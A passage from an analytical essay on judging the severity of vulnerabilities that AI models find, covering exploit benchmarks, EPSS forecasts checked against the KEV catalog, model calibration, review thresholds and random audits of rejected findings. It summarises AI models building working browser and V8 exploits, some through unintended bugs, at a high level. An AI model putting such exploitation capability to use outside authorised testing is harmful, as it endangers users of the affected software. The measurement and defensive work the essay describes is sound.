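Almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash, so they don't show that most of the 50 crash categories were dangerous. Across this test and a second version that left those two bugs out, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The results are strong evidence about a few bugs but much weaker evidence about the others.

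They do, however, offer some support for trusting a model's judgment of which bugs matter. The model had to choose the most promising crashes, and separate runs kept choosing the same two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better when Anthropic removed those two bugs from the test. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suggested that Sonnet had correctly identified the two as the best candidates but spent its effort on them without being able to exploit them. If so, a model can learn to rank bugs by exploitability before it can prove that its ranking is right.

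The test was also easier than a real attack. Help Net Security notes that every trial began with a known crash and that Anthropic had removed Firefox's sandbox and other defenses. The sandbox limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser. A success shows that the bug is exploitable under those conditions. Against an ordinary copy of Firefox, an attacker would also have to get past the defenses, probably with further bugs.

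Another benchmark, ExploitBench, leaves such defenses on. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and a program rather than a model checks the results. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws, which in a browser amounts to controlling a whole tab. So although removing the defenses made the Firefox test easier, the model can also exploit flaws with defenses on.

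### How much a failure is worth

How far a failed attempt should lower a grade depends on how good the model is at exploiting bugs. Suppose that before the test, a bug has a 50% chance of being exploitable. Write *p* for that chance and *s* for the model's success rate on bugs that really are exploitable. If a working exploit is never a false alarm, the chance that the bug is exploitable after a failed attempt is:

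p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

If a bug has a 50% chance of being exploitable, a failed attempt by a model that can exploit only 1% of exploitable bugs lowers that chance to 49.7%. If the model can exploit 90% of them, a failure lowers the chance to about 9%. Failures therefore become more informative as models improve, though they never prove that a bug is safe.

The right value of *s* is hard to find. Researchers can measure it only on bugs they already know to be exploitable, and those may be easier to exploit than the bug in question. Mythos 5.1's 98% success rate on Firefox would be a poor choice, because the model could pick the easiest bugs in the set. Even if a model fails to exploit a particular bug, another model or a patient human expert might succeed.

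Models also sometimes fail because they stop too soon. In ExploitBench tests of Mythos 5.1, the testing software told the model to continue if it stopped before using its 300 turns, and the average number of steps it completed rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. A record of a failed attempt should therefore include the model, the time or turns it had, and the defenses that were switched on, so that somebody can judge whether to try again.

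### A working exploit for the wrong bug

A working exploit needs checking too, because it may not use the bug the model was supposed to test. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known bugs, a model has to break into a program and retrieve a secret. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times, but used the intended bug in only 157 of those cases. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. The other successes were real attacks, but they used different bugs, so they aren't evidence about the intended ones.

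ExploitGym uses a model to decide which flaw an exploit relied on, so it has some of the same problems as model review. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 and its predecessors, the model that wrote the exploit also acted as the judge. However, ExploitGym validated this kind of judge against cases that experts had reviewed.

A more independent check is to fix the bug and run the exploit again. If the exploit still works, it must depend on something other than that bug. ExploitBench does this for its lower steps by comparing the vulnerable program with the patched one. A newly discovered bug has no official patch, but a model can often write a trial one. The comparison is imperfect because a patch can block an exploit by accident, for example by changing the program's memory layout.

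Even an exploit that uses the right bug doesn't settle the severity grade, because the grade also depends on what access the attacker needs. In the MinIO case, the attacker needed the token that controls the whole group of servers. An exploit given that token could work every time, and the maintainers would still have good reason to call the flaw Medium. The tester has to decide what access the attacker starts with, and giving the attacker unrealistic access will make an unlikely attack look convincing.

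Many maintainers can't easily run this check themselves. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1. Its safeguards allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities but are designed to block exploit development. Security professionals can apply for wider access. A maintainer without it can find and grade a bug with the public model, but needs another way to prove that the bug is exploitable.

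## Forecasting exploitation: how EPSS is tested against events

A working exploit shows what an attacker could do with a bug, but not whether anyone will try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts whether attackers will try to exploit a bug in the next 30 days. Its maintainers can then count the attempts made in that period to see how accurate the forecasts were.

EPSS can't rank undisclosed findings like those in Anthropic's backlog, but it shows how testing a risk score against events can give people reason to trust it. This helps explain why severity grades are so hard to check.

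### What goes into a forecast

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, explain how version 3 worked. It used 1,477 variables for each CVE:

| Type of information | Variables |
|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected software | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Keywords in the description, such as "remote attacker" | 147 |
| References in the CVE entry, and their labels | 17 |
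| CVSS answers | 15 |
| Hacking and scanning tools that cover the flaw | 4 |
| Published exploit code | 3 |
| Presence on lists such as KEV | 3 |
| Mentions on Twitter | 3 |
| Days since publication | 1 |

Most of the variables identify vendors, but exploit code was the most influential type of information. The number of references in the CVE entry was the most influential single variable.

The model turns these variables into a probability with boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether exploit code is public, that ends in an estimate. The software builds one tree, then another to correct the errors of the first, and so on for 65 rounds. Their combined output is the forecast. The software learns the weights from past attacks, so nobody sets them by hand. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language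 models, which did slightly worse.

For version 3, the record of past attacks came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. They run decoy machines and monitor network traffic for known attack patterns. From July 2016 to December 2022, they recorded attempts against 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all published CVEs. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

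Version 1 forecast attacks over the first year after publication. Version 2 switched to 30 days because companies usually decide what to fix in the next round of patches. FIRST, which publishes both EPSS and CVSS, updates every EPSS score daily. In *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, Mertens (2026) looked up one recent CVE and found a score of 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,600.

Small monthly probabilities add up. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, combine a CVE's past scores, p₁ to pₙ, to estimate the chance that somebody has already exploited it:

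1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

One flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16 in any of the 30-day periods examined. After about 19 months, the formula gave a 70% chance that someone had exploited it. An organization that looks only at the current score could ignore such a flaw every month, even though the overall risk is high.

### Coverage, efficiency and effort

To test EPSS fairly, the maintainers have to withhold the test data from training. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes training on 12 months of data, ending two months before the present. The maintainers then compare the model's forecasts with the attacks recorded in those last two months.

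Tests of EPSS use three measures. Effort is the share of all CVEs that a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited CVEs that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected CVEs that attackers exploit. FIRST gave an example with 139,473 CVEs that had CVSS version 3 scores on October 1, 2023. Its data partners recorded exploitation attempts against 3,852 of them over the next 30 days.

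| Rule | CVEs selected | Exploited CVEs selected | Exploited CVEs missed | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 686 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS 10% or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 1,417 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule missed about twice as many exploited CVEs as the CVSS rule, but it selected only about a twentieth as many CVEs to fix. Most organizations can fix 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities a month, according to FIRST, so they could never finish the CVSS list. Lowering the EPSS cutoff would raise coverage but take more effort.

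FIRST chose 10% only as an example and recommends no cutoff, because organizations have different budgets and accept different amounts of risk. Empirical Security's *EPSS* also shows that the amount of work a given cutoff requires changed between versions 3 and 4, probably because version 4 was trained on more kinds of attacks.

### Versions 4 and 5

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares CVSS and EPSS at roughly equal coverage. Fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher would require fixing 50.7% of about 239,000 CVEs, or roughly 121,000. This covers 74.6% of the CVEs exploited in the following 30 days, at an efficiency of about 6%. Using EPSS achieves similar coverage by fixing about 6% of the CVEs, or roughly 14,000, at an efficiency of 47%.

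A random half of all CVEs would cover about half of the exploited ones. Compared with chance, the CVSS rule therefore does about 1.5 times as well and the EPSS rule about 12 times as well.

About a quarter of the exploited CVEs had CVSS scores below 7.0, so a severity gate set at High would have removed them even if every score was correct.

Version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May 4, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Empirical Security doesn't name the measure in its announcement, but says a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. Those values fit the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used for version 3.

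To calculate it, the researchers rank all CVEs by score and plot efficiency against coverage as the cutoff moves down the list. The area under the curve is the average efficiency across all levels of coverage. A random ranking's expected efficiency at any cutoff is the share of CVEs that attackers exploit. An area of 0.025 for a random ranking therefore implies that attackers exploited about 2.5% of the CVEs, or roughly 8,000 of 318,000.

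In a test on December 2022 data, EPSS version 3 scored 0.779, version 2 0.429 and version 1 0.300. CVSS scored 0.051, not far above a random ranking. These scores aren't comparable with the 2026 results, because the exploitation data changed between the tests and attackers had exploited a larger share of the CVEs in the earlier one, which makes a high score easier to get. So version 4's lower score of 0.514 doesn't mean it was worse than version 3.

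A model can rank vulnerabilities well and still give misleading probabilities. Jacobs and colleagues checked version 3's probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. They got 0.0162 and called it very low. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because exploitation is rare and forecasting 4% for every CVE would have scored about 0.04. Version 3 was still clearly better than that.

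The maintainers produced all these results themselves. Empirical Security's comparison of versions 4 and 5 is fair in that it used the same data for both, but outsiders can't repeat it. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its source code. FIRST does publish every past day's scores, which outsiders can check against public records of attacks.

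### Tests against the KEV catalog

EPSS does much worse when tested against CISA's KEV catalog, the obvious public record of exploitation. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, examined 250 CVEs that CISA added between March 2023 and July 2024. Just before CISA listed them, more than two thirds had EPSS scores below 36%, the cutoff that had best balanced coverage and efficiency in Jacobs's test.

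Parla looked more closely at 90 of these CVEs with CVSS scores of 9.0 or higher. All but two of those from 2022 or earlier had high EPSS scores before CISA listed them. Of the 57 newer ones, 42 had consistently low scores. Even some of the high scores that preceded a CISA listing came after attacks had begun. A flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing system, had a 90% score for more than a year before CISA listed it in May 2024, but researchers had reported widespread attacks on it in late 2020.

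*The KEV gap* (Kjoelen, 2026) reports a larger test with a much lower cutoff, an EPSS score of 10%. Of the 740 CVEs added to KEV since the start of 2023, 19% first passed the cutoff before their KEV listing, 57% passed it only afterwards, and 23% never reached it. Those that passed it before their listing did so an average of 201 days ahead.

Kjoelen, the security chief at the security company Barracuda, found little difference between EPSS versions 3 and 4. But he dates version 4 to September 2025, about six months after its release, so he counted some version 4 scores as version 3 scores.

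Scores often rise after a listing because KEV is one of the model's inputs. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, found that the scores of all 22 recent KEV entries studied jumped two days after CISA listed them. The median change was 121 times larger after the listing than before. The sample is small, and Netzer's employer, Nucleus, sells its own system for ranking vulnerabilities, but the result is consistent with Kjoelen's.

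These results don't show that the probabilities are wrong. If 100,000 CVEs each have a 1% chance of exploitation, attackers should exploit about 1,000 of them despite their low scores. A test that starts with exploited CVEs includes those 1,000 but leaves out the roughly 99,000 that weren't exploited. KEV also omits most of the record. In December 2022, fixing everything in it would have covered only 5.9% of the CVEs that the EPSS data partners saw attackers try to use.

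EPSS also had little chance to give a warning about many of the newer CVEs. Kjoelen found that CISA had listed 48% of them within a week of publication. Attackers were probably using many of these vulnerabilities before they had CVE identifiers.

Still, the tests show that EPSS is weaker at forecasting first attacks than the maintainers' averages suggest. Their test counts any attack in the next 30 days, including the latest of many on an old flaw. Much of the measured coverage probably comes from these repeat attacks, which are easier to forecast than the first attack on a new flaw. EPSS is a good way to rank a large backlog of published CVEs, but organizations shouldn't rely on it to warn them of new attacks.

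Mell and Spring also advise against using EPSS alone, and suggest treating the probability as 100% for any CVE in KEV. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* objects that this confuses past exploitation with future exploitation. Past exploitation doesn't make future exploitation certain, since attackers may lose interest in a flaw, but an organization that hasn't fixed a flaw in KEV has good reason to do so whatever the forecast. FIRST's own guidance, which Mell and Spring quote, is that evidence of exploitation should override an EPSS score.

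### What the sensors miss

Sensors record only the attacks they can detect. Sophos, a security company, points out that the outcome for each vulnerability is therefore either "exploited" or "unknown". EPSS has to treat "unknown" as "not exploited".

CERT/CC (2022), a vulnerability research group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, made a similar criticism of version 2. The group argued that "exploited" meant, in practice, that a detection rule had fired on the network of a customer who shared data with AlienVault or Fortinet. Only about 10% of CVEs had such a rule, so EPSS could not record attacks on the other 90%. CERT/CC guessed that the data came mainly from ordinary offices in North America, and warned against relying on the scores in hospitals, factories or power plants.

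The maintainers have since fixed part of this problem. Version 3 added data partners, and version 4 added evidence from malware and from software that monitors individual computers. By then, the partners were recording attempts to exploit about 12,000 CVEs a month. CERT/CC has also become more willing to use the scores, and its *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains how to include them in the SSVC decision tree.

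But better sensors don't solve the problem of attacks that nobody detects. If attackers exploit a flaw that EPSS scored near zero and nobody notices, the test counts the forecast as correct, and the same error enters the model's training data. The maintainers' results can therefore look good even where the sensors miss attacks. Jay Jacobs, one of the system's creators, says in Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* that the low-scoring KEV entries are more likely to need local access to the machine. Network sensors are bad at detecting such attacks.

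EPSS also has no information about a particular organization, so it estimates whether attackers will try to exploit a flaw somewhere, not whether they can reach it on a given company's machines or how much harm they would do there. CERT/CC advises organizations to check how many dangerous flaws on their own networks get low scores and how many harmless ones get high scores. A small company may see too few attacks to do this well.

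### Anthropic's advice and the replies to it

In April 2026, days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, a guide for organizations facing many more vulnerabilities. It recommends patching everything in KEV immediately, then every CVE above an EPSS cutoff that the organization chooses. It also recommends patching internet-exposed systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

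This order makes sense given the KEV tests. KEV lists known exploited CVEs that EPSS scores too low, and EPSS covers thousands of exploited CVEs that KEV leaves out. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, also argues for combining signals. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* welcomed the advice for saying publicly what many security chiefs already believed privately.

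The maintainers agreed with Anthropic too, but Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* argues that organizations also need to know which flaws matter on their own systems. The company benefits from this argument because it sells models trained on a customer's environment, but CERT/CC made much the same point four years earlier.

In CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), Aaron Weismann, security chief at the hospital group Main Line Health, questioned whether hospitals and utilities could patch so quickly when they depend on old hardware and software. A better ranking of vulnerabilities doesn't help much if nobody can safely update the affected systems.

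Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare called both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated", arguing that AI has cut the time attackers need to minutes while EPSS relies on 30 days of historical data. He is wrong about the data, because 30 days is the period EPSS forecasts, and FIRST describes training on a year of data. His concern about speed is more serious, because Anthropic itself warns in its advice that exploits can appear within hours of a patch, and a score that changes once a day may arrive too late.

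EPSS can't score vulnerabilities without CVEs, although James Robinson, security chief at Netskope, expected it to be extremely useful for the ones that Mythos and similar models find. Anthropic's advice also doesn't cover which of 30,000 undisclosed findings a reviewer should open next.

Version 1 used only 16 variables and ran in a spreadsheet, so a company could score an unpublished flaw itself. The maintainers gave up that option in version 2 by moving the calculation to a central system that could use far more data. Many of the most useful variables, such as published exploit code and the number of references, have little or no data for an undisclosed flaw anyway.

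Version 1 still did about six times as well as CVSS in the December 2022 test. Someone could therefore try to build a similar forecast for undisclosed findings from facts such as the type of flaw and the affected software. It would probably be much less accurate than the current EPSS, and its builders could test it only on findings that later became public.

### Why severity has no such test

EPSS estimates the probability that a sensor will record an attempt to exploit a CVE by a fixed date. After that date, the forecast can be checked against the sensor records, which are incomplete, but the forecasters don't decide the outcome.

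A severity grade describes potential harm, and for most flaws nobody records an attack that would show that harm. Even an attack wouldn't settle the grade, because one victim might lose an afternoon to the same flaw that puts another out of business. If someone had used the Temporal flaw to disrupt another customer's workflows, Claude and the company could still have disagreed about whether the harm was Low or Critical.

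Counting attacks can't show whether a severity grade is correct either. Attackers exploit only about 6% of High and Critical CVEs in a given month, but the grades of the other 94% may still be correct. A flaw can be extremely dangerous even if it is in software that few attackers care about. A correct grade may also prevent the attack that would have confirmed it, because maintainers and users fix Critical flaws first.

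Testers can check some of the judgments behind a severity grade, such as whether an attack works without an account or gives control of the machine. But someone still has to decide how much each answer should count, and CVSS's maintainers settled that by asking experts.

A developer could also ask a model for the probability that a maintainer will grade its finding High, then check the forecast when the maintainer replies. This would fairly quickly produce a score much like the one EPSS gets. But the score would measure how well the model predicts maintainers' grades, which can differ widely from those of other assessors. The curl team and CISA, for example, placed the same flaw at opposite ends of the scale.

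## Calibration, thresholds and the findings nobody reads

If a model forecasts how maintainers will grade its findings, a developer can test whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When the model gives each of 100 findings a 70% chance of a High or Critical grade, about 70 should get one. A severity gate needs this kind of accuracy, because skipping a finding makes sense only if the finding is unlikely enough to be serious. ("Serious" here means that a reviewer would grade it High or Critical.)

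### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester groups forecasts with similar probabilities and finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. Suppose reviewers check 100 findings:

| Model's probability that a finding is serious | Findings | Serious on review | Gap |
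|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 20% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.60 × 15 + 0.40 × 10, or 13 points.

The forecasts were too high in the first group and too low in the second. ECE doesn't measure the direction of these errors, but the direction matters when a threshold is used to choose which findings to review. If reviewers saw only findings above 50%, they would discover the overestimates in the first group as they worked, but they would not see the 12 serious findings in the second group.

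A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell serious findings from the rest. In this example, 57 of the 100 findings were serious, so a model that gave every finding a 57% chance of being serious would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help anyone choose what to review.

A label such as "High" can't be calibrated if it has no probability attached. If reviewers confirm 40% of a model's High grades, nobody can tell whether that is too few without an expected rate. A developer could set one in advance, for instance by defining High as an 80% chance that a reviewer will choose High or above. Past reviews can also supply a probability. Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the High and Critical grades they had checked by May, so in that batch a High or Critical grade corresponded to about a 62% chance of confirmation.

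dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes replacing labels with a small classifier that gives a probability for each possible verdict. A finding with a 45% chance of being confirmed, a 40% chance of needing review and a 15% chance of being rejected would then look different from one with a 95% chance of being confirmed. The evidence that this improves grading is thin, since dos Santos ran each version of the system once, on one target.

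### How well calibrated are the models?

None of the following researchers asked a model how likely a newly found vulnerability was to be serious, but they tested related skills.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models trivia, exam and prediction questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of success, but the true chance was under 10%. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on the age questions overall, with an average expected calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 15 for the others. These questions have little in common with reading code, but grading a new flaw from incomplete facts is also hard,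 so overconfidence wouldn't be surprising there either.

For *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write code for 100 tasks that invite security mistakes. They asked each model how likely its code was to be secure, then attacked the code with tests. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 25 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 46 for GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of it from overconfidence. When the models wrote patches for real multi-file projects, the ECE was between 69 and 74 points for all three.

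Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The researchers told the models to assume that their code worked, then counted any code that failed its ordinary tests as insecure. Calibration improved when they left out the broken code. The task also differs from severity grading, because a model that is too sure its own code is safe might still exaggerate the bugs it finds in other people's.

The best results come from a task in which models predicted averages. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise. They replaced the experts with copies of one model, each prompted with a different professional background. To test calibration, they took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents, hid one result at a time, and had five copies estimate it from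 the rest in a single round. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had ECEs of 1.6 to 4.1 points. Their individual estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

A model that grades a new vulnerability has much less information than the panels in this test, which knew how similar agents had done on the same benchmark. Each success rate also covered at least 40 tasks, and a model can correctly predict that an agent will solve 30% of the tasks without knowing which ones. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true results fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the benchmarks. The true result fell within the panelists' plausible range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

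A model with a good estimate still has to express it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting system. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the forecast was. A model could score up to 1 by using stronger words for higher numbers and using all seven phrases. GPT-5.4 scored highest on both tasks, with 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty. Its uncertainty score rose to 0.57 when the researchers compared its words with the variance of the forecasts instead.

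The low scores on uncertainty are a little unfair to the models. Even in the least certain forecasts, the probabilities were typically within about 7 points of their average, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd way to describe them. The models were also given the probabilities, whereas a bug finder has to produce its own. Still, a reviewer would want to know how firm an estimate is. A 5% chance based on reading the whole program deserves more trust than one based on a two-line report, but either could lead to a grade of Low.

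A low average expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a failure on the cases that matter most to a gate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models as content moderators on about 1,400 short texts, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7 points, but it let through 54% of the harmful texts. Its ECE was 6 points on harmless texts and 31 on harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything, so its ECE was 3 points on harmful texts and 73 on harmless ones.

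These are small models judging short texts, which is very different from analyzing a program. But the problem with averages could be worse for severity. Half of Hu's texts were harmful, while serious bugs are probably a small minority of the findings below a gate, so errors on those bugs would barely affect the average.

Hu also found that overconfidence is easy to reduce. Fitting one number per model to make all its probabilities less extreme cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any decision or the order in which each model ranked the texts by confidence. A developer could adjust severity forecasts in the same way, but would need reviewed examples of both the findings the gate passed and those it rejected.

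### When a finding is worth reviewing

Once a finding has a probability, two costs determine whether to review it. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is serious, *L* the loss if a serious finding goes unreviewed, and *C* the cost of a review. Skipping the finding costs *p* × *L* on average, and reviewing it costs *C*. A review is therefore worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

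If a review costs $500 and missing a serious vulnerability costs $50,000, a finding is worth reviewing when its chance of being serious is above 1% (500 / 50,000). These amounts are illustrative, but they show that the right threshold can be far below 50%. A reviewer using this threshold should open findings with a 2% chance of being serious, even though about 98 of every 100 will turn out to be minor.

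The loss varies widely between projects. The threshold rises to 10% for a $5,000 loss and falls to 0.01% for a $5 million loss, so a single threshold can't suit both a hobby project and a library that billions of devices use. The formula also holds only if a review always prevents the loss. If maintainers fix only half of the serious bugs in time, a review is worth half as much and the threshold doubles.

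Another assumption is that there are enough reviewers. Reviewing the 16,817 findings that Mythos Preview had rated Medium or Low by May would cost $8.4 million at $500 each. If the budget is smaller, the reviewers should start with the findings whose review would avoid the largest expected loss per dollar, which is *p* × *L* / *C*.

dos Santos adds the option of reporting a finding without any human check, which wastes the recipient's time if the finding is false. If a false report costs $2,000, skipping a $500 review saves money whenever the chance of a false report is below 25%. By that calculation Anthropic should skip most of its reviews, since more than 90% of the High and Critical findings it had checked by May were real. But Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches, and they would probably put the cost of a false report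 much higher. The reviewers also correct grades and write the detailed reports that maintainers work from.

A 1% threshold requires very precise forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz's ECEs of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points are excellent for predicting a benchmark result, but they are larger than the threshold itself. A model would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 3% chance, and a developer would need to review hundreds of the lowest-ranked findings to check whether it could.

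### What the May figures leave open

To judge a severity gate, a developer needs to know its coverage, the share of all serious findings that pass it. EPSS's maintainers can estimate coverage because their sensors record attacks on CVEs with low scores as well as high ones. Nobody reviews the findings that score too low to pass a severity gate, so the developer lacks the equivalent data.

Anthropic's May figures show how much this matters. Suppose a gate had sent reviewers only the 6,202 findings rated High or Critical. At the 62.4% confirmation rate, about 3,870 of those are serious. Nobody knows how many of the other 16,817 are, so the percentages in the first column here are hypothetical:

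| Share of lower-rated findings that are serious | Serious findings missed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 168 | 96% | 62.4% |
| 5% | 841 | 82% | 62.4% |
| 10% | 1,682 | 70% | 62.4% |

Efficiency is the same in every row. Reviewing more of the 6,202 would make the 62.4% more precise, but it couldn't show which row is right. People who read only the findings that pass the gate would see the same results whether the gate had missed 168 serious vulnerabilities or ten times as many.

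With the illustrative costs above, whether the gate is a good idea also depends on the missing number, the share of lower-rated findings that are serious. If it is 5%, reviewing all the lower-rated findings would cost $8.4 million and avoid about $42 million in losses. At 1%, the costs and savings would be about equal. At 0.1%, the reviews would avoid less than $1 million in losses, so the gate would clearly be a good idea.

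The models tend to overstate severity, which is some reason to hope for the top row. But a model that usually overstates severity can still understate many findings. Al Haddad and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, the most accurate of their four models, also understated urgency more often than the other three.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening result was positive. A study that includes only patients who had the biopsy will leave out most of those the screening test wrongly cleared, which makes the test look better than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on this "verification bias" and connects it to "selective labels", where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.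 Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017.

Anthropic's November table shows how large the effect can be. The firms graded 1,411 of its findings High or Critical. Claude had already rated 1,373 of those High or Critical, which looks like 97% coverage.

But the table contains 1,430 findings that Claude rated High or Critical and only 438 that it rated lower, whereas in the May list the lower-rated findings outnumbered the others by almost three to one. The firms raised 38 of the 438 (8.7%) to High or Critical. If the same share of all 16,817 lower-rated findings in the May list were serious, a gate at High would miss about 1,460 serious findings, and its coverage would be only about 73%.

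The 73% isn't reliable either. It corrects for the small number of lower-rated findings in the table, but not for the table's bias toward severe findings. A finding that a firm raised to High was more likely to appear in the table, so the true share is probably below 8.7%.

According to *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), giving more weight to underrepresented cases can correct the estimate if selection depends only on facts the analyst has, such as the model's grade, but not if it depends on the outcome itself. The paper's remedy is to select some cases at random, so that the analyst knows how each one was chosen.

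### Auditing the rejected findings

To audit a severity gate, reviewers draw a random sample of the findings it rejected and grade them as carefully as the ones that passed. Picking the most suspicious rejects by hand might catch more bugs, but it wouldn't show how many remain.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) worked out such a method for hospital records in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. In their example, an algorithm flagged breast cancer patients whose cancer had probably returned. Reviewers read the records of every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. If the sample is one in 50 of the unflagged patients, each missed case in it stands for about 50 among all the unflagged patients.

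Suppose reviewers drew 300 of the 16,817 lower-rated findings and judged six to be serious. The estimated rate would be 2%, which implies about 336 missed serious findings and coverage of 92%. With only six cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so coverage could be from about 84% to 97%.

Finding no serious bugs in the sample would be better news, but some could remain in the pile. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that 300 random findings include no serious ones is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *r* is 1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the sample size.

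| Random rejects reviewed, none serious | Highest plausible rate | Serious findings that could remain | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 975 | $25,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 168 | $150,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 | $1.5 million |

If the threshold is 1%, a sample of 300 with no serious findings would be just enough to justify leaving the rest unread. Reviewing that sample would cost a small fraction of the $8.4 million needed to review them all. The curl team's 45 findings, all rated Medium or Low by Anthropic's scanner, included no serious ones. Even if those 45 had been drawn at random from all projects, they could only have shown that the rate of serious findings was below about 6%.

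*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a real audit of a scanner that the researchers built for "skills", the add-ons that people install in AI agents. They reviewed 50 random findings that one of the scanner's filters had rejected and found no missed vulnerabilities, which gives the 5.8% limit in the table. They estimated that an earlier filter had missed about 39 vulnerable skills, for coverage of about 89%.

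If a process has several filters, each one needs its own audit. For example, a sample of the 16,817 graded findings could not include a bug in a file that Mythos Preview had ranked too low to open.

The same researchers also tested whether a language model could replace their manual review of the scanner's findings. On 848 suspected code vulnerabilities, a model that read the whole function kept only 63.5% of the real ones. A version that read just the nearby lines kept 90.5% but let through more false alarms. The researchers labeled every case by hand instead.

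An auditor can make better use of a fixed number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily. Tang and colleagues start with a small random sample, then shift the remaining reviews toward the groups where misses seem most common and adjust the totals for the uneven sampling. In their simulations, this gave more precise results when the misses were concentrated in a few groups and helped little otherwise. In Anthropic's November table, the firms raised almost the same share of Medium and Low findings to High or Critical (35 of 404 and 3 of 34), so sampling more Medium findings than Low ones may not help much. Three raised Low findings are too few to settle the matter, but dividing the findings by type of flaw or by how an attacker reaches the code might work better.

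Tang's calculations assume that the reviewers are always right, which isn't true of severity grades. If reviewers mistakenly rated 2% of minor bugs High, they would find about six "serious" bugs in a sample of 300 that contained none. A second person should therefore grade each apparent miss, without seeing the earlier grades, and check some of the findings the first reviewer called minor.

*X-LocVul* (2026), a study of software that detects and explains vulnerabilities, recommends that anyone who adds a confidence threshold report the vulnerabilities missed as well as the computing effort saved. The equivalent for a severity gate would be to report how many reviews it avoids and an estimate, with a margin of error, of how many serious findings it hides.

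### Minor bugs that combine

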